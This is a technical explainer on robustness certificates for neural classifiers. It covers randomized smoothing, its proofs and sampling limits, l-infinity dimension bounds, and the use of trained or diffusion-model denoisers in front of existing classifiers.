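# Certifying an existing classifier or designing one to be certified

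## What a robustness certificate proves, and the two ways to get one

A robustness certificate proves that no attack of a stated kind and size can change a classifier's answer on a particular input. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into classes. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute a score for each class and return the class with the highest score. An attacker can usually make such a network return a different class by altering an image so slightly that a person would not notice. The altered image is called an adversarial example. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) credit the discovery of adversarial examples independently to Biggio and colleagues, who treated them as a security problem, and Szegedy and colleagues, who named them.

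An obvious defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked inputs. At each step, an attack algorithm searches for the input change that raises the network's training error the most. The search only approximates the worst change, so the trained network may be hard to fool without anyone being able to prove it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, observe that one can usually conclude only that a specific attack found no way to fool the network. Stronger attacks later broke many defences of this kind, whereas a certificate also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

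There are two ways to get a robustness certificate. The owner of an existing classifier can leave it unchanged and build a certified system around it. A developer who has not yet trained a classifier can choose the architecture and training so that the proof is strong.

### The attacker's limits

A proof needs an exact statement of the changes the attacker may make, and this statement is the threat model. In the version that Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, use for their survey of the field, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and may add any change δ to the input x as long as the size of δ stays within a limit ε. Two measures of size dominate the literature:

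- The l2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²), where d is the number of values in the input.
- The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.

Radii in different norms can't be compared directly. For an input with two values, the permitted changes fill a disc under the l2 norm and a square under the l-infinity norm. Cohen and colleagues note that, for images with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a change with an l2 length of 1.0 can alter one pixel by 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. An l-infinity limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 8 levels. On an image from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each, such a change can have an l2 length of up to 1.74.

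An input's certified radius is the distance within which a proof shows that the classifier's answer stays the same. It can be smaller than the distance to the nearest input with a different answer, but it must never be larger.

### The simplest certificate

For a linear classifier, the two distances are equal and take only a few lines of arithmetic to compute. Suppose a two-class classifier computes the score w·x + b and labels x positive when the score is above zero. With w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 1), the score is 3×3 + 4×1 − 5 = 8.

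An attacker who adds δ changes the score by w·δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this product cannot fall below −‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂, and here ‖w‖₂ = √(9 + 16) = 5. Each unit of l2 length therefore lowers the score by at most 5. The attacker needs a length of at least 8/5 = 1.6 to bring the score from 8 to zero, so no smaller change can flip the answer. The bound is exact because δ = (−0.96, −1.28), which has length 1.6 and points directly against w, moves the input to (2.04, −0.28), where the score is zero.

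Under the l-infinity norm, the attacker can lower both values by the full perturbation size at once, so the score falls by up to 3 + 4 = 7 per unit of perturbation and the certified radius is 8/7, or about 1.14.

The certified radius is the margin (how far the score is from changing the answer) divided by the sensitivity of the score. Brau and colleagues stress that being easy to certify is different from being robust. If b were −12.9, the score would be 0.1 and the radius 0.02, which is just as easy to compute but almost useless. In a neural network, the sensitivity is the difficult part, because it varies from one region of inputs to another and its maximum can't be quickly read off the weights.

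### Stable answers and correct answers

This arithmetic doesn't use the true class of x. If the right answer for (3, 1) is "negative", the classifier is wrong, and the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong for every change shorter than 1.6. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that this is a problem for security, because an input that an attacker has already altered can have a certificate too. Their extreme case is a useless classifier that returns the same class for every input, and all its answers qualify for certificates.

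Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the system's answer is correct and provably stable at a stated radius. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test inputs that the certified system classifies correctly, with no proof required. Suppose a system classifies 800 of 1,000 test images correctly and certifies 560 at radius 0.5, but misclassifies 60 of those 560. Its clean accuracy is 80%, and its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 50%.

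Some of the remaining 300 correct answers may be open to attack, and others may be stable even though the method can't prove it. Running real attacks gives an upper bound on the stable share. If the best available attack within radius 0.5 flips 180 of the 800 correct answers, the true share of answers that are both correct and stable lies between 50% and 62%.

### Sound, complete, deterministic, probabilistic

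A sound method never certifies an answer that a permitted attack could change. A complete method also settles every case, by certifying each stable input and finding a counterexample for each unstable one. A method can be sound without being complete. In the linear example, someone who did not know the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality might use the cruder fact that a change of l2 length r moves neither value by more than r, so the score falls by at most 7r. This certifies a radius of 8/7, but it cannot certify a radius of 1.5, although the true distance is 1.6. The cruder bound never produces a false certificate, but it lowers certified accuracy.

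Complete verification of neural networks is computationally hard. It is NP-complete even for common networks built from ReLU units, which output either their input or zero. Li and colleagues report that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the true radius. In practice, the computation required by the leading verifiers grows exponentially with network size, according to *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark for training methods. Most certificates for large networks therefore come from incomplete methods, so a low certified accuracy may result from a fragile model or a loose proof.

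A certification method can be deterministic, which means it never certifies a radius that is too large, or probabilistic, which means it has a small chance of doing so. The main probabilistic method is randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most frequent answer. Its certificate depends on vote shares that it must estimate by sampling. Cohen and colleagues set the failure chance at 0.1% per input, so on average at most ten in 10,000 certifications should be false.

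*LipNeXt* (2026), which develops a deterministic alternative, argues that even this rate rules out smoothing for security-critical uses. That argument is stronger where a single failure is intolerable than where the classifier already errs on many ordinary inputs. The failure chance can also be set lower by using more samples, and Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to this setting.

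### What the proof assumes and where the model came from

Discussions of certification often conflate what the certificate assumes about the model with how the base classifier was made. The base classifier is the model inside the certified system whose outputs the certification procedure uses.

*Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (Schuchardt and Günnemann, 2022) gives the standard terms for what a certificate assumes about the model. A white-box certificate is derived from the model's weights and architecture. A black-box certificate uses only the model's outputs and holds for every model with the same outputs. This generality weakens the guarantee, because the proof has to cover the worst model that fits the observations. A gray-box certificate adds one structural fact about the model, which rules out some of those bad cases. For instance, if a classifier of three-dimensional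 point clouds ignores the position of the whole object, an attacker gains nothing by shifting all the points together, so only the rest of the change counts against the radius.

"Black-box" has another meaning in this literature, which causes confusion. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) uses the word to describe access, as when a customer of a commercial image service can send queries but cannot see the weights. Its certificate is black-box in the first sense whether or not the weights are visible.

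Some classifiers are off-the-shelf, meaning they were trained for ordinary accuracy without certification in mind and are certified unchanged. Others are first fine-tuned (further training of a finished model) or adjusted in some other way. Still others have their whole training or architecture designed for certification.

A black-box theorem applies to a classifier however it was trained, but the size of the certified radius depends heavily on the training. Salman and colleagues applied randomized smoothing to a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. With ordinary training, certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 0.5 was 4%. With training on noisy images, following Cohen and colleagues, it was 52%. A certificate that works for any model may therefore give a weak result, and people who use black-box certificates often train the base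 classifier specially. In an early example of fine-tuning, Lecuyer and colleagues placed a noise-removing network in front of a classifier and then fine-tuned the classifier.

Gray-box certificates likewise use both existing networks and classifiers trained to suit the certificate. *PatchGuard* (2020) defends against an attacker who can change one small patch of an image arbitrarily, a threat model that neither norm covers. Its proof requires each internal feature of the network to depend on only a small window of pixels. One network with this property was BagNet, which other researchers had already designed to make image classification easier to interpret. In *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (2023), Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues certify graph neural networks, which label the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. They trained their base classifiers with randomly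 deleted links and masked nodes to match the noise in the certificate.

*Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023) combines existing certificates for single nodes. It uses the fact that one attacker with one budget cannot be near every node at once. On the Citeseer citation graph, this raised the average number of certifiable feature changes from 7 to 351. The method accepts single-node certificates from any source, so it would also apply to a fine-tuned network.

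White-box verifiers can in principle analyze any network they support, but they tend to work poorly on networks trained in the ordinary way. Li and colleagues report that verifiers on such networks either run for a long time or return trivial bounds. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports a similar problem with adversarially trained networks. The usual remedy is certified training, which trains the network on a computed bound on its worst-case loss.

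In *Veriphi*, Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026) ran one verifier on networks with ordinary, adversarial and certified training. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained networks reached 94% certification at small perturbations, while a standard form of certified training gave negligible results. The small size of the perturbations probably explains much of the disagreement with other findings, since a verifier's bounds loosen as the permitted change grows.

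One can also alter a finished network until it satisfies a stated property, which *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (2024) calls network repair. Lipschitz networks such as LipNeXt are designed to be certified from the start, with an architecture that limits how fast the output can change. The table shows how the answers to the two questions combine.

| What the certificate uses | Off-the-shelf model | Fine-tuned or adjusted model | Model trained or built for certification |
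|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only (black-box) | ResNet-50 with ordinary training, in Salman and colleagues | Lecuyer and colleagues' classifier, fine-tuned behind a noise-removing network | ResNet-50 trained on noisy images, after Cohen and colleagues |
| Outputs and one structural fact (gray-box) | BagNet, a design borrowed from interpretability research, in *PatchGuard* | A fine-tuned graph network under the collective certificate of Schuchardt and colleagues (the theorem allows it; not one of their experiments) | Graph networks trained with deleted links and masked nodes, in Scholten and colleagues |
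| Weights and architecture (white-box) | Ordinarily trained networks under the verifier of Deshmukh and colleagues | Network repair | *LipNeXt* |

### Which object holds the certificate

When a verifier succeeds on an existing network, the certificate applies to that network, and the owner can deploy it unchanged. With certified training or a Lipschitz architecture, the certificate also applies to the network that is deployed, but the developer has to make a new network and accept whatever accuracy it has.

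Randomized smoothing instead makes a new classifier, the smoothed classifier, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. The certificate covers only this smoothed classifier. Salman and colleagues state that their method, which adds a denoiser to remove the noise before classification, leaves the pretrained model itself no more robust. An attacker who can query that model directly faces no defence. Clean accuracy must also be measured on the smoothed system. In their ImageNet experiments with full access to the ResNet-50, the denoised system reached 33% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 60%. PatchGuard also certifies a modified system, since it masks suspicious features before adding up the evidence for each class.

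A certificate can also cover a detector that runs alongside an unchanged classifier and rejects suspicious inputs. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* that such a detector rejects every successful attack within the stated radius, given a valid bound on the classifier's sensitivity over all inputs. No useful bound of this kind is available for ordinary pretrained networks, so they use a local estimate instead.

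On a standard CIFAR-10 network, their detectors rejected every attack in the evaluation, but the formal guarantee covered only 62–82% of those attacks. That figure is a share of the attacks tried, which is weaker than a guarantee for each input. The detectors can also reject many clean images. At a radius of 0.5, one version rejected 93.6% of them, and the rate fell to 32.2% only when the researchers trained the classifier adversarially.

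## Certifying any classifier by adding noise

Randomized smoothing can certify any classifier by running it many times on noisy copies of an input. Lecuyer and colleagues proved the first guarantee for it using inequalities from differential privacy, a theory of how to release statistics without exposing individual records. Their radii were smaller than necessary. Cohen and colleagues derived the largest radius that the votes on noisy copies alone can support, and most later work starts from their procedure.

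### The procedure

For each value in the input, the procedure draws a random number from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ (the noise level) and adds it. The smoothed classifier's true answer is the majority vote over all possible noisy copies, which Cohen and colleagues estimate from a sample. Their procedure certifies an input x in four steps:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of x and note the most frequent class, A.
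2. Run it on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for A.
3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound, pA, on the true vote share of A. The standard formula for yes-or-no counts, the Clopper–Pearson interval, gives a bound that is too high at most 0.1% of the time.
4. If pA is above one half, output class A with the radius σΦ⁻¹(pA). Otherwise, abstain.

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. If A wins 90,000 of the 100,000 votes, the confidence bound is about 0.897 and the radius is 0.63. Step 2 uses fresh copies because a class that won the first round by luck would otherwise look stronger than it is.

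Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, and a CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds. Predicting a class without a radius is much faster. For that, Cohen and colleagues use as few as 100 copies, which took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, and abstain unless the top class leads the runner-up by a statistically significant number of votes. The system abstained on 12% of test images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. Few of these abstentions replaced a correct answer, because the smoothed classifier was wrong on most of the images where the system abstained.

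An attacker can exploit the abstentions. A change just inside the certified radius may make the top two classes nearly tie, and a system that samples only a few votes will then abstain often. The certificate still holds, because it guarantees only that the true majority stays the same.

### Why no attack inside the radius succeeds

The full theorem also uses an upper bound, pB, on the vote share of every other class. It states that the smoothed classifier returns A for every change with an l2 length below

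R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The four-step procedure sets pB = 1 − pA, as if all the remaining votes went to a single rival class, which reduces the formula to σΦ⁻¹(pA). A tighter upper bound on the rival's probability gives a larger radius. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.05, R is about 0.73 instead of 0.64.

The proof looks for the base classifier that would do worst under attack. An attack δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies from x to x + δ. Suppose all we know is that the base classifier assigns 90% of the original cloud to A. It may then return other classes on the remaining 10%, and the question is where those errors would hurt most after the shift. They hurt most at points that are rare in the original cloud and common in the shifted one. At a point z, the density of the shifted cloud divided by that of the original is

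exp((δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖₂²/2)/σ²).

This ratio grows steadily in the direction of the attack δ and stays constant at right angles to it. The worst base classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, returning A on the near side, a half-space, and another class on the far side. The argument is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which statisticians use to find the most powerful test between two hypotheses.

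For this worst classifier, the boundary lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x, and an attack of length r reduces A's vote share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ). In the example with σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, an attack of length 0.3 leaves A with 75% of the votes, and the share doesn't fall to one half until the length reaches 0.64. Any other base classifier with the same pA gives A at least as large a share under the same attack. With more than two classes, the same reasoning gives an upper bound on any other class's share, and R is the attack length at which that bound meets the lower bound on A's share.

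Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*, give a shorter proof and express the result as a limit on slope. For any base classifier, Φ⁻¹ of the vote share changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. As in the linear example, the certified radius is the margin divided by the sensitivity. The margin is now Φ⁻¹(pA), and the sensitivity is at most 1/σ whatever the network's weights are. Adding noise replaces the network's own sensitivity, which is very hard to compute, with a bound that the user sets by choosing σ.

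### What noise and sampling cost

Noise hides the content of the image, so a user cannot get an arbitrarily large radius by raising σ, even though the formula alone seems to allow it. The table gives Cohen and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 for base classifiers trained on images with the same noise level. Classifiers trained without noise certify almost nothing. The second column shows the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify.

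| Noise level σ | Largest possible radius | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.25 | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.46 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 1.90 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 3.81 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

On ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.00. Only the noisiest system certified anything at radius 3.0, where its certified accuracy was 12%. A user has to pick the noise level for the radius that matters and accept the lower accuracy on all inputs, including those that nobody attacks.

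The zeros in the table come from sampling and do not show that the classifiers are fragile. Even if the classifier labels all n noisy copies A, the true probability of A could be slightly below 100%. The best lower bound on it at an error rate of 0.001 is 0.001^(1/n). For 100,000 samples this is about 0.99993, which caps the radius near 3.81σ. For 10,000 samples the cap is near 3.20σ. At σ = 0.25, the cap for 100,000 samples is 0.95, so certified accuracy at radius 1.0 has to be zero, even though it was 25% at radius 0.75.

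More samples raise the cap very slowly. A million unanimous votes give a radius of about 4.35σ, and 5σ would take roughly 24 million. Extra samples help mainly on inputs where the votes are almost unanimous. When the vote share is near 90%, they hardly change the radius, as the earlier drop from 0.64 to 0.63 shows.

### The price of the black box

Cohen and colleagues also proved that their formula is tight. For any change longer than R, there is a base classifier with a flat boundary that has exactly the observed vote shares but whose smoothed version changes its answer. No proof can therefore enlarge the radius without using further facts about the model.

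A tight certificate gives the largest radius the evidence allows, but the smoothed classifier in use may be far more stable than that. Two examples in Cohen and colleagues' appendix show the extremes. In one, the base classifier is linear, so smoothing leaves its decisions unchanged and the certified radius equals the exact distance to the boundary. For the linear classifier in the previous section, with σ = 1, the input (3, 1) would get 94.5% of the votes and a certified radius of 1.6, which is the true distance.

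At the other extreme is a classifier of single numbers that returns "negative" between −0.61 and 0.61 and "positive" everywhere else. With σ = 1, "positive" gets 54% of the votes at zero and more at every other point. The smoothed classifier therefore returns "positive" everywhere and no attack can change its answer, but the certificate at zero has a radius of only 0.1. The radius is this small because the certificate must hold even if the 46% of votes for "negative" all lie on one side.

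*Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes certification as a search for the worst function in a set known to contain the real classifier. If the set contains every function with values between 0 and 1, the search gives Cohen and colleagues' radius. If the set contains only the real classifier, the radius is exact but usually impossible to compute. Each extra fact about the model shrinks the set, so the radius grows or stays the same.

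### Using the runner-up's votes

The easiest extra fact to obtain is how the other classes divide the remaining votes, because the sample already contains those votes. If class A has 45% of the votes and no other class has more than 20%, the four-step procedure abstains, while the full formula with σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 0.18.

The statistical difficulty is that the certifier must bound the votes of every class at once. The usual correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of classes, which is 1,000 on ImageNet. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* that some earlier work divided it by only two, which does not give the promised confidence. They use the first small sample to merge the unlikely classes into one group. This typically leaves three to five groups to bound, so each bound can be tighter.

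### Using the slope of the vote share

Levine and colleagues asked how much a certifier gains by also knowing how steeply the vote share changes at x. The worst-case half-space classifier makes the share fall as steeply as the noise allows, so a gentler measured slope rules it out. In the new worst case, class A fills a slab between two parallel boundaries, with x somewhere inside it.

The most favourable measurement is a slope of zero, which places x in the middle of the slab. Their formula then gives the following gains:

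- At a vote share of 60%, the radius rises from 0.25σ to 0.68σ.
- At 90%, it rises from 1.28σ to 1.64σ.
- At 99%, it rises from 2.33σ to 2.58σ.

These are upper limits, because Levine and colleagues proved that their certificate is also tight. Knowing the slope helps most on inputs that were barely certified and adds little to large radii. The slope can be flat even when the errors do not surround x evenly, since two regions of errors on opposite sides of x can cancel each other's effect on it.

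Measuring the slope also takes many samples. In Levine and colleagues' method, the sample size grows in proportion to the number of input values, and even on handwritten digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels they saw no significant gains below ten million samples. They therefore designed a variant that needs fewer samples, called dipole smoothing, which tests each noise pattern together with its mirror image. If the base classifier errs on both x + ε and x − ε, the two errors lie in opposite directions, and a single attack cannot move towards both. The sample size for this test does not depend directly on the number of input values. With a million samples, dipole smoothing gave modest gains on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, mostly for images with small radii.

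Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues independently derived the same l2 certificate in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* and found the same marginal gain. Their safe region extends furthest in the direction in which the vote share rises, rather than equally in all directions like a ball, so it helps more against attackers who cannot choose their direction freely. On CIFAR-10, the gains were significant for attacks on the red colour channel alone and for attacks with a limit on the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. A straightforward estimate of the full slope would have taken about ten billion samples per CIFAR-10 image, so they estimated only the few summary numbers that the certificate needs, using 200,000 samples.

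### Using a limit on the base classifier's own slope

The half-space classifier's score for A jumps from 1 to 0 at its boundary. A base classifier with a known Lipschitz constant L cannot jump like this, because its score changes by at most L per unit of distance. In the worst case, its score falls from 1 to 0 over a distance of at least 1/L. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) uses this argument to derive a smaller Lipschitz constant for the smoothed classifier, and Delattre and colleagues turn it into a general formula for the radius. The certifier has to average the base classifier's scores instead of counting votes, because a vote always jumps from one class to another.

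With σ = 0.12, L = 4 and an average score of 0.9, the ramp is 0.25 wide and the radius given by the formula rises from 0.15 to about 0.18. The benefit fades when σ is much larger than the width of the ramp, because the noise then blurs a ramp and a sharp edge almost equally. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (2023) describes another benefit of a small Lipschitz constant. The scores vary less between noisy copies, so the same number of samples gives a tighter confidence bound.

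The obstacle is finding a valid L. Multiplying the limits of the separate layers gives a safe value, but for a ResNet-110, a standard image network, trained at σ = 0.25, Delattre and colleagues got about 3 × 10¹² this way. That value is too large to be useful, because a ramp 1/(3 × 10¹²) wide is practically a sharp edge. A search for steep spots near the test inputs found slopes of only about 25, but this doesn't prove that 25 is a valid L, because the search may have missed something steeper. For LiResNet, a network designed to have a small Lipschitz constant, multiplying the limits gave 9 and the search gave 7.9.

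On a LiResNet trained with noise, the new formula brought the certified curve on CIFAR-10 closer to the accuracy measured under real attacks. For that comparison, Delattre and colleagues used slopes found by search, and they call the result an approximation. The result supports their explanation of why smoothed classifiers resist attacks better than their certificates guarantee, but it does not certify the inputs.

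Levine and colleagues objected that a Lipschitz-constrained base classifier defeats the purpose of smoothing, which is to avoid restrictions on the network. The objection holds for the owner of an existing classifier, since an ordinary network has no useful Lipschitz constant L. But a developer designing a network anyway can combine smoothing with a Lipschitz constraint.

### Attacks that may change every pixel

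Gaussian noise suits the l2 norm. An l-infinity attack of size ε changes the input by an l2 distance of at most ε√d, where d is the number of input values, so the usual certificate converts an l2 radius R into an l-infinity radius of R/√d. On CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, and the radius of 0.64 from the earlier example shrinks to about 3/255. On ImageNet images at the usual 224 × 224 pixels, √d is about 388, and the same radius covers less than half a brightness level per pixel.

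Certifying the common limit of 8/255 on those photographs would require an R of 12.2. With 100,000 samples, the radius can't exceed 3.81σ, so σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white. CIFAR-10 would require an R of only 1.74, but Cohen and colleagues' best classifier in the table certified just 14% of images at a radius of 1.5.

A different noise distribution might seem to be the remedy, and for l1 attacks it is. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, certified 42% of ImageNet images at an l1 radius of 2.0 with uniform noise, compared with 26% for the Laplace noise in earlier work. For l-infinity attacks, three groups showed in early 2020 that no choice of noise removes the factor of √d:

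- Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, considered noise drawn independently for each value from the same symmetric distribution. At vote shares of 90% and 10%, their bound implies that no such noise can certify more than about 1.74 times the Gaussian radius at the same σ. Uniform noise does much worse, since its radius shrinks with d instead of √d.
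- Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, allowed any noise distribution that works for all base classifiers. They proved that for a fixed l-infinity radius the variance of the noise must grow in proportion to d in at least 99% of the pixels. Dividing the Gaussian l2 radius by √d is therefore close to the best possible method.
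- Yang and colleagues even let the noise distribution vary from input to input. They required only that some smoothed classifier can still tell distant inputs apart, and again found that the l-infinity radius cannot shrink more slowly than 1/√d.

The proof by Kumar and colleagues shows where the factor comes from. It uses a base classifier that adds up all the input values and compares the total with a threshold. An attacker who raises every value by ε moves the total by εd, while independent noise moves it by only about σ√d, because most of the random changes cancel. The attack therefore moves the total more than the noise does once ε reaches the order of σ/√d.

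These theorems limit the radius for a given amount of noise, but they don't limit how much noise an image can tolerate. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger versions of a picture remain recognizable under stronger noise. If a photograph has twice as many pixels along each side, averaging blocks of four halves the noise, so a classifier that does this could withstand twice the σ. That would cancel the doubling of √d. Higher resolution by itself therefore need not make l-infinity certificates worse, but it doesn't make them better either, and they are already weak for images the size of CIFAR-10's.

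The theorems also assume that the certifier has only the vote shares. Mohapatra and colleagues proved that all the derivatives of a Gaussian-smoothed classifier at one input together determine its values everywhere. A certifier with all these derivatives could compute the exact region in which the top class keeps more than half the votes, and the dimension limits would not apply. In practice, Mohapatra and colleagues used only the first derivative. Using it against l-infinity attacks still takes a number of samples proportional to d, and four million samples per CIFAR-10 image gave a small improvement over R/√d.

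## Putting a denoiser in front of an existing classifier

An ordinary classifier gains little from randomized smoothing because it cannot recognize noisy photographs. At σ = 0.25, the smoothed version of Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50, which had not been retrained, classified 12% of unattacked ImageNet images correctly and therefore certified only 4% at an l2 radius of 0.5. An ordinary ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 fell to 10% under noise, the same as guessing among ten classes. Training on noisy images raises certified accuracy on ImageNet from 4% to 52%, but the owner of a finished classifier may be unable or unwilling to retrain it.

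Salman and colleagues instead put a denoiser, a second network that removes noise from images, in front of the classifier. The two networks together form the base classifier, so the smoothing theorem still applies.

Attackers broke many earlier defences that also cleaned images before classifying them. Those defences tried to remove the attacker's change, but an attacker can design a change that survives the cleaning. In denoised smoothing, the denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise that the defender added. If it does this badly, the vote shares fall and the radii shrink, but the certificates stay valid.

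### Training a denoiser for a given classifier

Salman and colleagues trained their denoisers with two different losses. The reconstruction loss is the average squared difference between the denoised image and the original:

L = average of ‖D(x + δ) − x‖₂²,

where D is the denoiser and δ is the Gaussian noise. It needs neither labels nor a classifier, but it counts every pixel error equally, whether or not the error affects the classification.

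The stability loss is the cross-entropy between the classifier's probabilities for the denoised image D(x + δ) and its own answer for the clean image x. It is small when the classifier still assigns that answer a high probability. Training changes only the denoiser's weights. This loss needs no human labels either, because the target is the classifier's own answer.

Denoisers trained for stability gave better certificates than those trained for reconstruction, even though their images looked worse. In one example, the stability-trained denoiser left strange artefacts in an image of an elephant, and the reconstruction-trained one did not. Training with the stability loss from scratch took too much computation on ImageNet, so Salman and colleagues first trained for reconstruction and then fine-tuned for stability. For the ResNet-50, the first stage took about 9 hours on four V100 graphics cards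 and the second took 42. A separate denoiser has to be trained for each noise level.

With full access to the ResNet-50, adding the denoiser raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 4% to 33%. The gap to a classifier trained on noise was wider at larger radii. At radius 1.0, the denoised system certified 14% of images, compared with 39% for the noise-trained classifier. At radius 1.5, the figures were 6% and 29%.

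The stability loss requires gradients, which show how the classifier's output responds to each pixel. A customer who can only send queries cannot compute them. Salman and colleagues therefore trained the denoiser on surrogates, other classifiers whose weights they had, and then attached it to the hidden classifier. With a smaller ResNet as the surrogate, the hidden ResNet-50 reached 31% at radius 0.5, almost as much as with full access. The gap was larger on CIFAR-10, where the query-only system certified 20% at radius 0.5 even with 14 surrogates, compared with 41% with full access.

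Salman and colleagues also tested the method on commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft Azure, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, whose models are not public. On all four, adding a denoiser gave higher certified accuracy than smoothing the service directly, and denoisers fine-tuned on surrogates generally did best. Because every query cost money, they used only 100 images and 100 noisy copies of each. At σ = 0.25 and the usual error rate of 0.1%, even 100 unanimous votes can't certify a radius above 0.375. With 1,000 copies the limit is about 0.62, and the Azure results improved with that many.

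### Using a diffusion model as the denoiser

A diffusion model is an image generator that learns by removing noise. During training, it learns to estimate the noise in images that range from slightly noisy to almost pure noise. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) realized that publicly available diffusion models were already better denoisers than the ones Salman and colleagues had trained for the purpose. Lee had tried the same idea in 2021 and certified 41% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5. Carlini and colleagues think the diffusion models of the time were not yet good enough.

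The only technical problem is that the two methods scale their noise differently. Randomized smoothing adds noise to the image, x + σε, where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. A diffusion model also fades the image as the noise grows. At step t of its noise schedule, its input is

x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε,

where α_t falls from 1 towards 0. Dividing by √α_t gives x plus noise with standard deviation √((1 − α_t)/α_t). The two kinds of noisy image therefore match at the step where

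σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t.

These diffusion models use pixel values from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, which doubles the noise level. For σ = 0.5 on the usual scale, the equation becomes 1 = (1 − α_t)/α_t, so α_t = 0.5. The procedure for each noisy copy is then:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the image at the chosen σ.
2. Convert the pixel values to the diffusion model's range and multiply them by √α_t, which is about 0.71 in the example.
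3. Run the diffusion model once to estimate the noise, and subtract the estimate to get a clean image.
4. Classify that image and count the answer as one vote.

The votes go into Cohen and colleagues' formula as before. Changing σ only requires choosing another step t, so one diffusion model works for every noise level.

For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues combined a 552-million-parameter diffusion model with a 305-million-parameter BEiT classifier that classifies 88.6% of ordinary test images correctly. They tested the system on 1,000 images, with 10,000 noisy copies of each. At noise level σ = 0.25, it certified 71.1% of the images at radius 0.5, and its clean accuracy was 82.8%. At σ = 0.5, it certified 54.3% at radius 1.0, with a clean accuracy of 77.1%. At σ = 1.0, it certified 13.1% at radius 3.0, with a clean accuracy of 60.0%. A user who wants the 13.1% at radius 3.0 has to accept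 50.0% at radius 0.5 instead of 71.1%.

At radius 0.5, this was 14 percentage points better than any earlier method, including those that train the classifier for smoothing. But at radius 3.0, the best specially trained classifier in the comparison did better, with 23.4%.

Carlini and colleagues also investigated why a diffusion model beats a denoiser made for a single noise level. They trained seven diffusion models on CIFAR-10 with different ranges of noise and measured how accurately an unchanged classifier labeled the denoised images. At σ = 0.5, the classifier's accuracy was 60.1% with a denoiser trained only on that noise level, 68.1% with one trained on three levels, and 72.3% with one trained on the full range. Training on other noise levels evidently improves a denoiser even when it will be used at only one.

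### One denoising step or many

To generate a picture, a diffusion model normally takes hundreds of small steps. At each step, it estimates the clean image, mixes this estimate with the current noisy image and adds a little fresh noise. Carlini and colleagues use only the first estimate. It is blurry, but unmodified classifiers recognize it more often than the sharp picture that the full process produces.

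The reason is that the first estimate already uses all the information in the noisy image. Each later step adds noise, which destroys some of that information, and the model replaces it with plausible detail learned from its training images. At σ = 1.0, this can turn a photograph of one thing into a realistic photograph of another, which in effect sets the class before the classifier runs.

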